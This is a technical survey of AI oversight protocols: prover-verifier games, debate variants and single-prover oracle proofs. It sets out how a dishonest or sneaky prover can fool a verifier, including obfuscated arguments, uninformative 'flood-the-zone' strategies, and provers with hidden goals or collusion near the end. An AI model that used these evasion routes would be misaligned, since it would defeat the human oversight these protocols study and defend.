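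Such a policy exists for every pair of reports here, because the two intervals have a combined length of at most 8 and cannot cover a scale of 10. So truth-telling can be an equilibrium. But if Bob reports 5 and Alice reports 6, a policy of 2 is best only if the judge expects the truth to be around 2. Bob would then have overstated the figure by 3, although he wants it lower. A policy of 9 is best only if the judge believes Alice understated the figure by 3, although she wants it higher.

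The size of the disagreement hardly matters either. If Alice reports 5.1 and Bob 5, the nearest policy that deters both is almost 4 away, so an honest error of 0.1 would move the judge's decision by that much. Ambrus and Takahashi report that Marco Battaglini had already objected that many equilibria of this kind depend on implausible beliefs, and they respond with a condition called *diagonal continuity*, which requires the policy to approach the truth as both experts' observations approach it. No truthful equilibrium in this example meets this condition.

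With larger biases, the judge can't deter both provers from lying, even by holding implausible beliefs. If Alice wants a verdict more than 3 points above the truth and Bob wants one more than 3 points below it, then after reports of 6 and 5, the verdicts that would reward Alice for lying and those that would reward Bob together cover the whole scale. The judge therefore has no safe verdict, as in the example with only two verdicts.

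### Asking each expert about something else

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that the problem can disappear when the question has several dimensions. With more than one expert, full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest. Ambrus and Takahashi explain the construction with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. The judge takes the education figure only from the right-wing analyst and the military figure only from the left-wing one, so each reports on a matter where their interests match the judge's. Because the two reports concern different things, they can't contradict each other, so no pair of reports is off-path and the judge needs no off-path beliefs.

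This works if spending can take any value, including negative ones. But with a fixed budget of 100 and no negative items, one analyst might report 70 for the military and the other 50 for education. These figures add up to 120, so they can't both be right, and the judge still has to form a belief in response to contradictory reports.

In this example the judge can still respond well to a contradiction by spending everything on healthcare. That is the worst outcome for both analysts, so it deters them however strong their biases are. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that with a bounded set of states, full revelation remains possible under arbitrarily large biases exactly when such a shared worst point exists. But it would be absurd to give healthcare the whole budget because two reports differ by 1.

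Meyer and colleagues find a milder response. Both analysts report both figures, and the judge adopts the lower figure for each item. If one reports 30 for education and 50 for the military, and the other reports 34 and 48, the judge spends 30 and 48 and gives the remaining 22 to healthcare. Neither analyst can raise spending on a favourite item by exaggerating, and a small mistake changes the budget only slightly. Their theorem assumes that the set of policies is convex and that the judge is unsure of the direction and size of the analysts' biases, which may be arbitrarily large. Under those assumptions, whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, one with proportionate responses also exists.

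This depends on the corners of the budget triangle. Ambrus and Takahashi show that on a bounded two-dimensional set with a smooth edge, no fully revealing equilibrium is diagonally continuous, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. A designer would therefore have to know the shape of the set of options and roughly what each prover wants before relying on a mild response.

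All of these results assume that the experts observe the state perfectly. If they sometimes misread it at known rates, contradictions occur on the equilibrium path, so Bayes' rule applies to them. Ambrus and Lu (2014), in *Almost fully revealing cheap talk with imperfectly informed senders*, find equilibria that come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the noise shrinks, provided that the set of states is large enough. Lu (2017) requires equilibria to survive a broad class of beliefs about the noise, and finds that full revelation is then impossible even in large state spaces. The second result better fits a judge who doesn't know e₁ and e₂.

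Off-path beliefs also affect what people do. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested Battaglini's idea in laboratory games with two senders and a two-by-two grid of states. A receiver could extract more information from two senders than from one, but how much depended partly on how the experimenters specified off-path beliefs.

### Letting the judge check

In the earlier true-or-false example, Alice and Bob want opposite verdicts. Suppose the judge also has a free and perfect test of the disputed fact, and runs it after a contradiction and adopts the result. Neither prover can then gain by lying, and the judge doesn't need a view about who was more likely to err. Fining whichever prover the test contradicts makes honesty strictly better than lying.

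If testing reduces the judge's payoff, the judge's belief matters again. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 and each test subtracts 0.05. If the judge gives the claim a probability of ½, testing raises the chance of a right verdict from ½ to 1, so the judge tests. At a probability of 0.01, testing raises that chance only from 0.99 to 1, so the judge rejects the claim without testing, and Bob can defeat any true claim by denying it. Committing in advance to test every contradiction would deter him. If each prover errs once in 1,000 reports, keeping that commitment reduces the judge's average payoff by only about 0.0001 per question.

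An imperfect test causes the same trouble. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and supports the claim. A judge who started at ½ now believes the claim with probability 0.9. One who started at 0.01 ends at

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08,

and still rejects it. Even if the judge commits to following the test, a liar succeeds one time in ten, so the fine for losing has to exceed 1/9 of what a favourable verdict is worth.

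Sometimes a prover can supply evidence that nobody can forge. If every false claim has a counterexample, and Bob wants false claims rejected, he will produce it. The judge can reject when Bob shows a counterexample and accept when he doesn't. This works only if Bob has the counterexample. If only Alice had it, she would keep it to herself, and the judge could learn nothing from her silence.

A prover's failure may not look unexpected to the judge. Bob is silent whenever the claim is true, so silence is on the equilibrium path. Suppose true and false claims are equally likely beforehand, and Bob overlooks one counterexample in 20. The probability that a claim is false after he stays silent is then 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. The judge accepts these claims and cannot tell from the exchange which ones are false.

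### Which player commits first?

A trained verifier is easier to commit to a strategy than a human judge, because its designers can freeze the network. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* examines when they should do so. In its basic game, the verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and a single prover argues for "yes" whatever the truth. Each player chooses a strategy by fixing the weights of its network. The players can choose in either order or at the same time, and the question can arrive before, between or after their choices, giving eight versions of the game.

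Complete and sound protocols are equilibria in only three of these orderings. In two, the verifier commits to a strategy first and sees the question afterwards, and every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol. In the third, both players commit simultaneously before seeing the question, which also allows a useless equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can pick a rule that always gives that question's answer, so it doesn't need to learn to check anything.

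When the prover commits first, it does best to be uninformative. The prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". With equally many true and false claims and no information, the verifier says ½ every time, and the prover's loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the prover's messages instead reveal the answer with 90% reliability. The verifier then says 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, and the average loss is

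−½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ≈ 1.20.

The prover therefore prefers to hide the answer, a failure that the paper calls "flood-the-zone".

A verifier that commits first has to withstand the prover that would best exploit it. The experiments test this by freezing the trained verifier and then continuing to train the prover, or using an optimizer to adjust the messages directly. In one task, the verifier has to decide the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image. It can look at only part of the image, and the prover suggests where. The verifier trained against an adversarial prover still recognized all the true claims and rejected nearly all the false ones, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had no resistance to false claims. Passing this test doesn't prove that a verifier is sound against every message, because an optimizer can miss a convincing falsehood.

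The theory behind these results assumes that some deterministic verifier makes no errors with the right prover and never accepts a false claim from any prover. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that zero soundness error confines a protocol to NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. Once they allow errors, equilibria and valid protocols no longer match. They call a protocol valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. In their counterexample, the verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false ones with probability at most 5/8, so the protocol is valid. But the prover's current strategy gets false claims accepted with probability only 3/8, and the prover could raise this to 5/8 for one of them by changing strategy, so the protocol is not an equilibrium.

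Their example of the reverse, an equilibrium that isn't valid, seems to contain a mistake, since its prover would do better by sending a different message. But a simpler case shows that an equilibrium can be invalid when the verifier minimizes its average number of errors. Suppose 99% of claims are true and the verifier has two possible rules. One accepts everything, and the other rejects every false claim but accepts only 60% of the true ones. The first rule is wrong 1% of the time and the second 39.6% of the time, so a verifier that commits first will accept everything.

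Hammond and Adam-Day replace the average with the worst case. Their verifier minimizes the sum of its highest error rate on any true claim and its highest on any false one. In the example, accepting everything scores 0 + 1 = 1 and the stricter rule scores 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, so the verifier now chooses the stricter rule. They prove that, if a valid protocol exists, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier leads. The approximation is loose. If the best protocol has a total error of 0.2, a prover counts as playing well enough when its loss is within 0.8 of the minimum. The theorem therefore mostly restates the requirement that the two errors add up to less than 1.

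The theorem extends to two provers who can agree on a joint strategy and share random numbers beforehand, but can't communicate during questioning. Soundness must hold against every pair of strategies, including coordinated lies. This goes further than the sceptical judge's rule above, which deterred only one liar at a time.

Worst cases are hard to train for because a data set contains only some of the possible questions. In a test on Python programs with inserted bugs, Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. As a rough measure of worst-case performance, they counted the problems the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. The two-prover version did best on this measure. Both it and the one-prover version improved average accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The training used neither of the paper's methods for worst-case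 loss.

### Separating the answer from the proof

Training a prover to be checkable can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the work between two models. A *solver* learns to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. During training, the translator sometimes plays a "sneaky" role, in which it tries to make a wrong answer convincing.

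Kim and Lee's solver, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, answered 57.0% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary way, with one model producing both the answer and the proof, scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that this prover might have done better if it had been able to reason before writing its proof, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of separating the two tasks. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

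When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for the wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects it. The guarantee therefore covers only accepted answers, and the solver may still be wrong often. Kim and Lee prove that in the game where the verifier leads, equilibria correspond exactly to faithful translators with complete and sound verification. But their proof that every equilibrium has these properties requires a verifier that can reach zero loss, which they justify by assuming that a perfect classifier of solutions is available. A verifier that could classify every solution correctly would not need the translator's proof. If the best available verifier makes some errors, as a small language model will, an equilibrium can include a verifier that accepts false proofs.

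## What changes when the provers cannot compute everything?

Game theory assumes that a player can play a best response whenever one exists, however hard it is to compute. Provers with unlimited computing power can meet this assumption. If Alice makes a false claim that the equilibrium rules out, Bob can search every possible continuation of the debate and play a winning reply, even if the search would take a real computer longer than the age of the universe. Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result relies on such provers. The prime-counting debate from the first section also relies on Bob knowing, at every step, which half of the range has the false count.

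### A flaw that neither prover can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. According to their summary, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They named this the *obfuscated argument* problem and had no fix for it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with an example they credit to Barnes. Let N be the product of two random primes, each 1,024 binary digits long. Alice claims that N is prime because no number from 2 to the square root of N divides it. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob disputes one half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge can test by division.

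Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because the Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that a number is composite without finding a factor. But to dispute the right half every time, he has to find the factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The security of RSA depends on this difficulty. Alice doesn't need to know the factor. If Bob guesses which half to dispute, he has to be right roughly 1,024 times in a row, which happens about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates.

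A winning strategy for Bob still exists. For any particular N, one could write the factor into his instructions, and he would win. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium for that N, Bob therefore picks the right half every time, and the equilibrium certifies that Alice's lie would lose. In practice the lie wins, so Alice has a reason to tell it, and the problem is no longer confined to off-path moves. To capture what real debaters can do, one has to evaluate a single strategy on far more questions than anyone could memorize answers to.

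If the judge rules against Alice whenever Bob insists that her argument has a flaw he can't find, the judge will also reject real primes, because an honest Alice might defend a prime with an argument of the same shape and a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint. Ruling for Alice in these cases would mean accepting composite numbers as prime. Here the judge could run the Miller-Rabin test directly, but most questions have no such shortcut. Barnes has since described the problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because a judge can always avoid false verdicts by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated.

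### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024) avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of the computation behind her answer. Bob names a step he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on, and the verifier checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. With a million steps, the honest debater performs about 20 million operations and a person judges one step.

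Alice can't use her argument about N here, because she would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. If she can write an argument down, Bob can check it line by line, and an argument for a false claim must have a wrong line somewhere. This is why the protocol has the honest-prover certificate described in the first section. Bob's check is no harder when he didn't expect the argument.

The drawback is the length of the argument. In the software example from the first section, Alice would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The method also excludes claims that have no argument of manageable length in which a person could check every line.

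People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to judgements that vary at random. They require the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if the probabilities of individual judgements all shift by less than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. An average over many people's answers meets this condition with a small K, but a test of whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed answer can reverse the result. The number of human judgements is constant for a given K, but the constant is large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × log 100 samples to settle a dispute, or about 20 million if the logarithm is natural. A tighter analysis might reduce this number.

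### Betting on where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate* brings recursion back but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice chooses which one to examine. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the original version. In the corrected version of July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". The verifier draws a "yes" or "no" with that probability and pays Alice a small amount if it matches her answer.
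2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The verifier draws one combination and works out what it implies for the claim they came from, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. If Alice said "too low", she gets this number minus Bob's earlier estimate. If she said "too high", she gets the negative of that, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing.
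5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains in a round. The stakes grow each round by a factor ρ, which the designer chooses. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the opening payment is 1/256, and the rounds are then worth up to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely. His estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice can't gain from comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says that his estimate of 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

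0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob has defended himself without locating the flaw. But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same estimates. He is completely wrong about the main claim but wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim. He can then spread that error over ten more subclaims, and after three levels he is wrong by only 0.001 when a person checks.

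Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *ρ-stable*: if each subclaim has a probability of error of at most ε, the main claim's must be at most ρε. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. When 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and a majority decides, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, because 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the result. If Alice's argument is ρ-stable and Bob misstates the main claim by some amount e, he must either misstate at least one subclaim by e/ρ or be inconsistent. Since the stakes grow by a factor of ρ, he cannot reduce his loss by moving the error to a subclaim. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he does at least 3e/256 worse than if he had been honest.

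### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem gives an honest-prover certificate. If Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is stable, then whatever Bob does, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over the protocol's random draws, where d is the number of levels.

The other side is a follower certificate. For each strategy that Alice might use, some Bob can hold her average payoff to

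(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as the designer likes, at a cost in Bob's size. From these two bounds Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a result about Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem then allows unstable arguments on only one question in 25,600, and the same goes for questions with subclaims that Alice can't answer.

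To show that a suitable Bob exists, the proof starts with one who considers all answers equally likely. Whenever a small program that can consult Alice can tell Bob's estimates from the truth, on average over questions, the proof adjusts his estimates to defeat that program. After a limited number of adjustments, no such program remains, so the final Bob is not much more complex than Alice.

Nobody can carry out this procedure, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, not how to find him. "Not much more complex" also allows a large factor. The bound on his size is proportional to

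q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. With five subclaims per level, three levels, ρ = 2 and a target of 95% accuracy, this is nearly 4 trillion times n, apart from an unspecified constant. A trained Bob might need far less, since this is only an upper bound.

The construction offers little protection when Alice makes an unexpected move. It weights Bob's errors by how often each subclaim arises when this particular Alice plays, so a subclaim she never proposes gets no weight, and Bob's estimate for it could be anything. If Alice does propose it, the theorem guarantees only that some other Bob would do well against an Alice who behaves this way, but the judge is reading a transcript from a debate with the original Bob.

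In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said the protocol didn't solve the examples from the original account of obfuscation. Arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be right, are not stable. She saw more hope in protocols that could recognize when the debaters would know where any flaw was. Irving told another reader that Bob must know what Alice knows, which he thought reasonable if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's context or reasoning. A stronger Alice could use arguments Bob can't defend against.

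### The error in the first version

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors of the paper, found and fixed the mistake. They replaced the definition's *conditional* probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others, with *marginal* probabilities, which describe how likely each subclaim is on its own.

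An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and a majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If all three studies rely on the same faulty data set, they are wrong together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Each study's marginal probability of error is the same in both cases. The corrected definition has to hold for every joint distribution with those marginals, including the one produced by the shared data set.

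The goal in the 2025 post was to find arguments in which confidence grows from one level to the next, so that 90% belief in each subclaim might justify 95% belief in the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving had proved that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but they doubted that a judge could tell whether evidence was independent. An unreviewed forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works through the case of a shared blind spot, in which adding more votes doesn't help. Under the corrected definition, Alice no longer has to show that her evidence is independent, but ρ can't be below 1 for any argument whose subclaims matter, so errors that cancel out never count in an argument's favor.

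### Sampling instead of searching

In the July 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues said they believed that a guarantee on average over questions was the best one could hope for. But the protocol of Li and colleagues, which the first section introduced with a debate about a majority of papers, gives a guarantee for each question separately, for the same class of problems. All four of them also worked on the July 2026 paper.

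At each level, Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Her answers must imply what she said about the current claim under a rule agreed in advance, such as majority vote, or she loses. Bob then measures how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers, and she loses if that sensitivity exceeds an announced limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the protocol, and she must defend her answer to it at the next level. At the last level, a person judges a single claim.

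The measure is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of subclaims is *sensitive* if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse the overall result. Each subclaim i has a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and the weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets these conditions is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the stability parameter ρ of prover-estimator debate.

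Suppose a claim is true if an inspector's report is right and at least two of three laboratory measurements are right. Alice says all four are right. Every sensitive set contains either the report or at least two measurements, so the best weights are 1 for the report and ½ for each measurement, for a total of 2.5. Bob divides each weight by the total, so he picks the report with probability 40% and each measurement with probability 20%. If the claim is false, either the report is wrong or at least two measurements are, so he picks a wrong item at least 40% of the time.

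The general proof takes the same route. Suppose that Alice is defending a false claim and has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims that she answered wrongly. Correcting these answers would reverse the overall result, so B is sensitive and its weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most the limit ρ, so the probability that Bob picks a subclaim in B is

(sum of tᵢ over B) / (sum of all tᵢ) ≥ 1/ρ.

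Alice has to defend another falsehood at the next level with at least this probability. After d levels, the person finds a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

The bound of 1/ρ applies at each level after any exchange that leaves Alice defending a false claim, whether or not anyone expected her to end up defending it. Bob doesn't need to know how she makes mistakes or which subclaims are false. His chance of picking a false subclaim is the same even if neither debater can locate the flaw.

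With a limit of 4 and three levels, a false answer loses at least one run in 64 on average. The chance that it loses none of 293 runs is at most (63/64)²⁹³, or just under 1%. Each run ends with one human judgement, so the debate needs 293 judgements. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom.

If the people at the bottom never make mistakes, an honest Alice wins every run, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. If their errors make her lose one run in 1,000, she has about a one in four chance of losing at least once in 293 runs. The judge could wait for a second loss before rejecting, which reduces the share of true answers rejected to 3.5% but lets up to 5.6% of false ones through.

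A verdict based on a single run would be almost worthless. Once Bob picks a subclaim that Alice answered correctly, she can be honest for the rest of that run and win. In this example, Alice could lie and still win 63 runs out of 64.

The limit on ρ also shuts out some true claims. If Alice says that s of 99 papers support a conclusion, s − 49 of them would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is s/(s − 49). The last column assumes that the split is the same at all three levels:

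| Papers Alice says are supportive | ρ | Smallest chance of catching a lie per run |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.98 | 13% |
| 66 | 3.88 | 1.7% |
| 60 | 5.45 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0008% |

With a limit of 4, an honest Alice loses automatically if the true number is between 50 and 65. The designer can raise the limit to allow closer majorities, but the debate then requires more runs.

Alice's argument about the prime factors of N would pass the sensitivity check at this limit, because both halves of the range must be free of factors, which gives ρ = 2. The fixed number of levels stops her, since three levels are far too few to get from 10³⁰⁸ candidates to one that a person can test. The same restriction rules out the argument when N really is prime, so an honest Alice would have to find a different one.

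### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues say that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. In textbooks, a strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

Alice's honest strategy meets this definition if she can answer the subclaims and has an argument within the limit. She then wins every run against every Bob, so no strategy can do better.

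Bob's strategy doesn't meet it. Suppose a debate has one level, and a dishonest Alice always misreports the first 17 of the 66 papers she calls supportive. The prescribed Bob picks one of these 17 with probability 17/66, or about 26%. A Bob who always picked the first paper would win every time against this Alice, but never against one who misreports the last 17 instead. The prescribed strategy gives Bob a guarantee against every Alice but isn't the best reply to each one, much like choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors.

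The phrase is more accurate when the debate is repeated. Over 293 runs, a Bob who follows the prescribed strategy catches a false answer with probability at least 99%, so no other strategy could raise that probability by more than one percentage point.

For certifying a verdict, the guarantee is more useful than a Nash equilibrium. If Alice is honest, Bob loses whatever he does, so a Bob who always picks the first paper can be part of a Nash equilibrium. He would then miss an unexpected lie about any other paper, like the Bob in the second section who planned never to refute anything. The certificate is an honest-prover certificate because it holds only if Bob samples as prescribed.

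### A limit on every black-box protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better unless it uses more information about how the judgements are produced. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into one checker, which sees the full tree of subclaims and can exchange any number of messages with Alice. The checker may request judgements on m different claims at the bottom of the tree. If the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, some change to the judgements reverses the correct answer but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ.

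The proof looks at which claims the checker tends to ask about. Since any error set that reverses the answer will do, Alice's side of the argument can choose one that the checker rarely examines. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both situations, the checker needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4, three levels and an error of 1%, the lower bound is 63 judgements. The protocol uses 293, which is less than five times this bound.

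This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate needing only one human judgement, because the bound also includes the judgements that Bob has to predict for himself. In doubly-efficient debate, he may have to work through all 970,299 of them. Sampling requires more human judgements, but Bob doesn't have to do this search.

The bound treats human judgement as a *black box*, which a protocol can consult but not inspect. Classical interactive proofs get their power from inspecting the computation they verify. Li and colleagues doubt that human judgement can be inspected in this way, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption about it would help. They also ask whether a protocol could benefit from Bob being able to solve the same problems as Alice, since theirs does not use that ability.

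### One prover and no opponent

Bob's part is a fixed procedure, so a judge who could compute the weights could carry it out without him. A simple formula gives the weights for a majority vote, but a complicated rule for combining 99 answers might involve up to 2⁹⁹ sensitive sets. Without Bob, the soundness guarantee would not depend on an honest prover.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, aim to remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of which is truthful. Their single prover runs a computation that queries an *oracle*, a black box that might stand for human judgement or a database. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol of this kind can handle every such computation. If the output depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

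Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore assume that the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. When no question to the oracle depends on an earlier answer, the prover first records all the questions and answers. The prover and verifier then run an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of the record and rejects it if it differs in many places from every record that would produce the claimed output. The verifier also asks the oracle the questions in those entries and compares its answers with the recorded ones. Finally, the prover uses an ordinary interactive proof to show that these are the questions the computation would have asked.

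If the claimed output is false, robustness means the true record differs from every record supporting the claim in more than a fraction ε of its entries. The test then almost always rejects the true record. The prover could avoid rejection only by misreporting some of the selected entries, which the other two checks are meant to catch. For a computation with a million judgements and ε = 0.001, the verifier needs around 1,000 judgements, up to a constant factor, for each halving of the error probability. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send checksums in advance, and the number of judgements grows with the number of stages.

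This is an all-prover certificate for soundness, and it covers provers with unlimited computing power. But it bounds the error over all runs, not the error within the subset of runs where something odd happened. A prover could send a strange message only in the rare runs where the verifier's random choices favour a lie, and the verdict could be wrong in all of them.

A version that needs fewer judgements relies on the prover's limited computing power. The prover first commits to its whole record by sending a short code, or *hash*. A prover with unlimited power could find a second record with the same hash and switch to it later, but a realistic one cannot. The protocol then needs a constant number of rounds and a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many stages there are. Under a different assumption, that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one query is enough even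 if the computation isn't robust, but human judgement is not known to resemble such a polynomial. One can extend any database to a low-degree polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point depends on every entry, so the verifier needs a trustworthy source for that value.

Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol is less flexible than Li and colleagues' because the whole computation has to be fixed at the start. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice can decide how to split each claim as the debate proceeds. But Chen, Kalai and Xi's verifier needs no adversary and can make the error arbitrarily small in a single run.

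Chen, Kalai and Xi motivate their work with a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. This task is not robust, because one bad passage reverses the verdict. They suggest that redundancy can make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Redundancy doesn't save any judgements on the contract, though. If the contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still reverse the verdict. The fractional block sensitivity is 5,000/3, or about 1,667, so by Li and colleagues' bound a checker with an error of 1% needs more than 1,600 judgements, while reading the contract once takes 1,000. Doubly-efficient debate could reach a verdict with a person judging a single passage, but only if an honest Bob had read them all.

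## What if the surprise means that the provers have other goals or act together?

In equilibrium, a prover that can work out its best move and cares only about its payment would never make a move that lowers its payment. If a verifier sees such a move, some part of the model must be wrong. In the two-module game, Alice gets 2 for her true claim and at most 1 for a false one. If she makes a false claim anyway, she may have made a mistake or want something other than the payment, such as getting the faulty program accepted. In a longer game, the claim could be the first step of a plan. She and Bob may also have an understanding that he won't name the faulty module.

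Trembling-hand perfection treats every such move as a mistake. This can be a poor guess even when other goals are rare. Suppose one Alice in 1,000 wants the false claim accepted and always makes it, while the others make it by mistake once in 10,000 games. After the claim, the probability that Alice has another goal is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

### Is a player who has deviated still rational?

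Backward induction assumes that players would act rationally even in situations that only an irrational move could bring about. Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, finds this assumption hard to justify and proposes a weaker condition than Kreps and Wilson's sequential rationality.

Much of the argument has been about Robert Rosenthal's *Centipede*. In a version with three moves, Alice can stop, which gives her 2 and Bob 1, or continue. Bob can then stop, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 4, or continue. If he continues, Alice moves last. Stopping then gives her 4 and Bob 3, and continuing gives her 3 and Bob 6. Alice would stop at her last move, so Bob would do better to stop before she reaches it. Alice therefore stops at her first move.

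Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that the players reach this outcome if they have common knowledge of rationality at the start, meaning that each player knows that both are rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on. His condition requires rational choices even in situations that the players know they will never reach.

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, objects that a player stays on the equilibrium path because of what would happen if they left it. If Alice continues, Bob has evidence that she is irrational, and he would be foolish to ignore it. If he thinks she will continue again with probability q, he expects 3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q from continuing. When q is above 1/3, that is more than the 4 he gets by stopping. Binmore defends a Nash equilibrium in which Alice stops at once but Bob would have continued with probability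 1/3. With these payoffs, Alice would get an average of 2 by continuing, the same as she gets by stopping.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls a similar objection unsound and gives a proof that avoids it, assuming only that players choose rationally at moves they actually reach. Suppose the last move that play can reach comes after the first. The player who moves just before it knows that the game will end there, and would do better to stop one step earlier. So the first move must also be the last. Aumann notes that this weaker assumption doesn't produce backward induction in every game.

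I don't think either theorem can help a verifier who has just watched Alice continue, because her move contradicts the assumptions of both. *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny 1995) shows that rationality can't remain common belief throughout every play of the game. After a surprise, the players may have to give up some belief about each other, and the theory has to specify which one.

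One option is to give up only beliefs about past rationality. *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction* (2013) follows earlier work in describing backward induction as common belief in *future* rationality. Bob may think that Alice has just blundered, but he expects her to play well from now on. This is reasonable if her error was temporary. But if she made the false claim because she misread a file, she will probably defend it using the same misreading.

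In a public, zero-sum debate, Bob can respond to a surprising move without deciding why Alice made it, because his subgame-perfect strategy secures him at least the value of every subgame, whatever she does in it. If the payoffs don't sum to zero, his best reply can depend on how he explains her move.

### When the surprise is part of a plan

*Forward induction* treats an unexpected move as purposeful. *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) lists backward induction and iterated dominance, the repeated removal of dominated strategies, among the conditions a stable solution should meet. Iterated dominance often leads to the same outcomes as forward induction.

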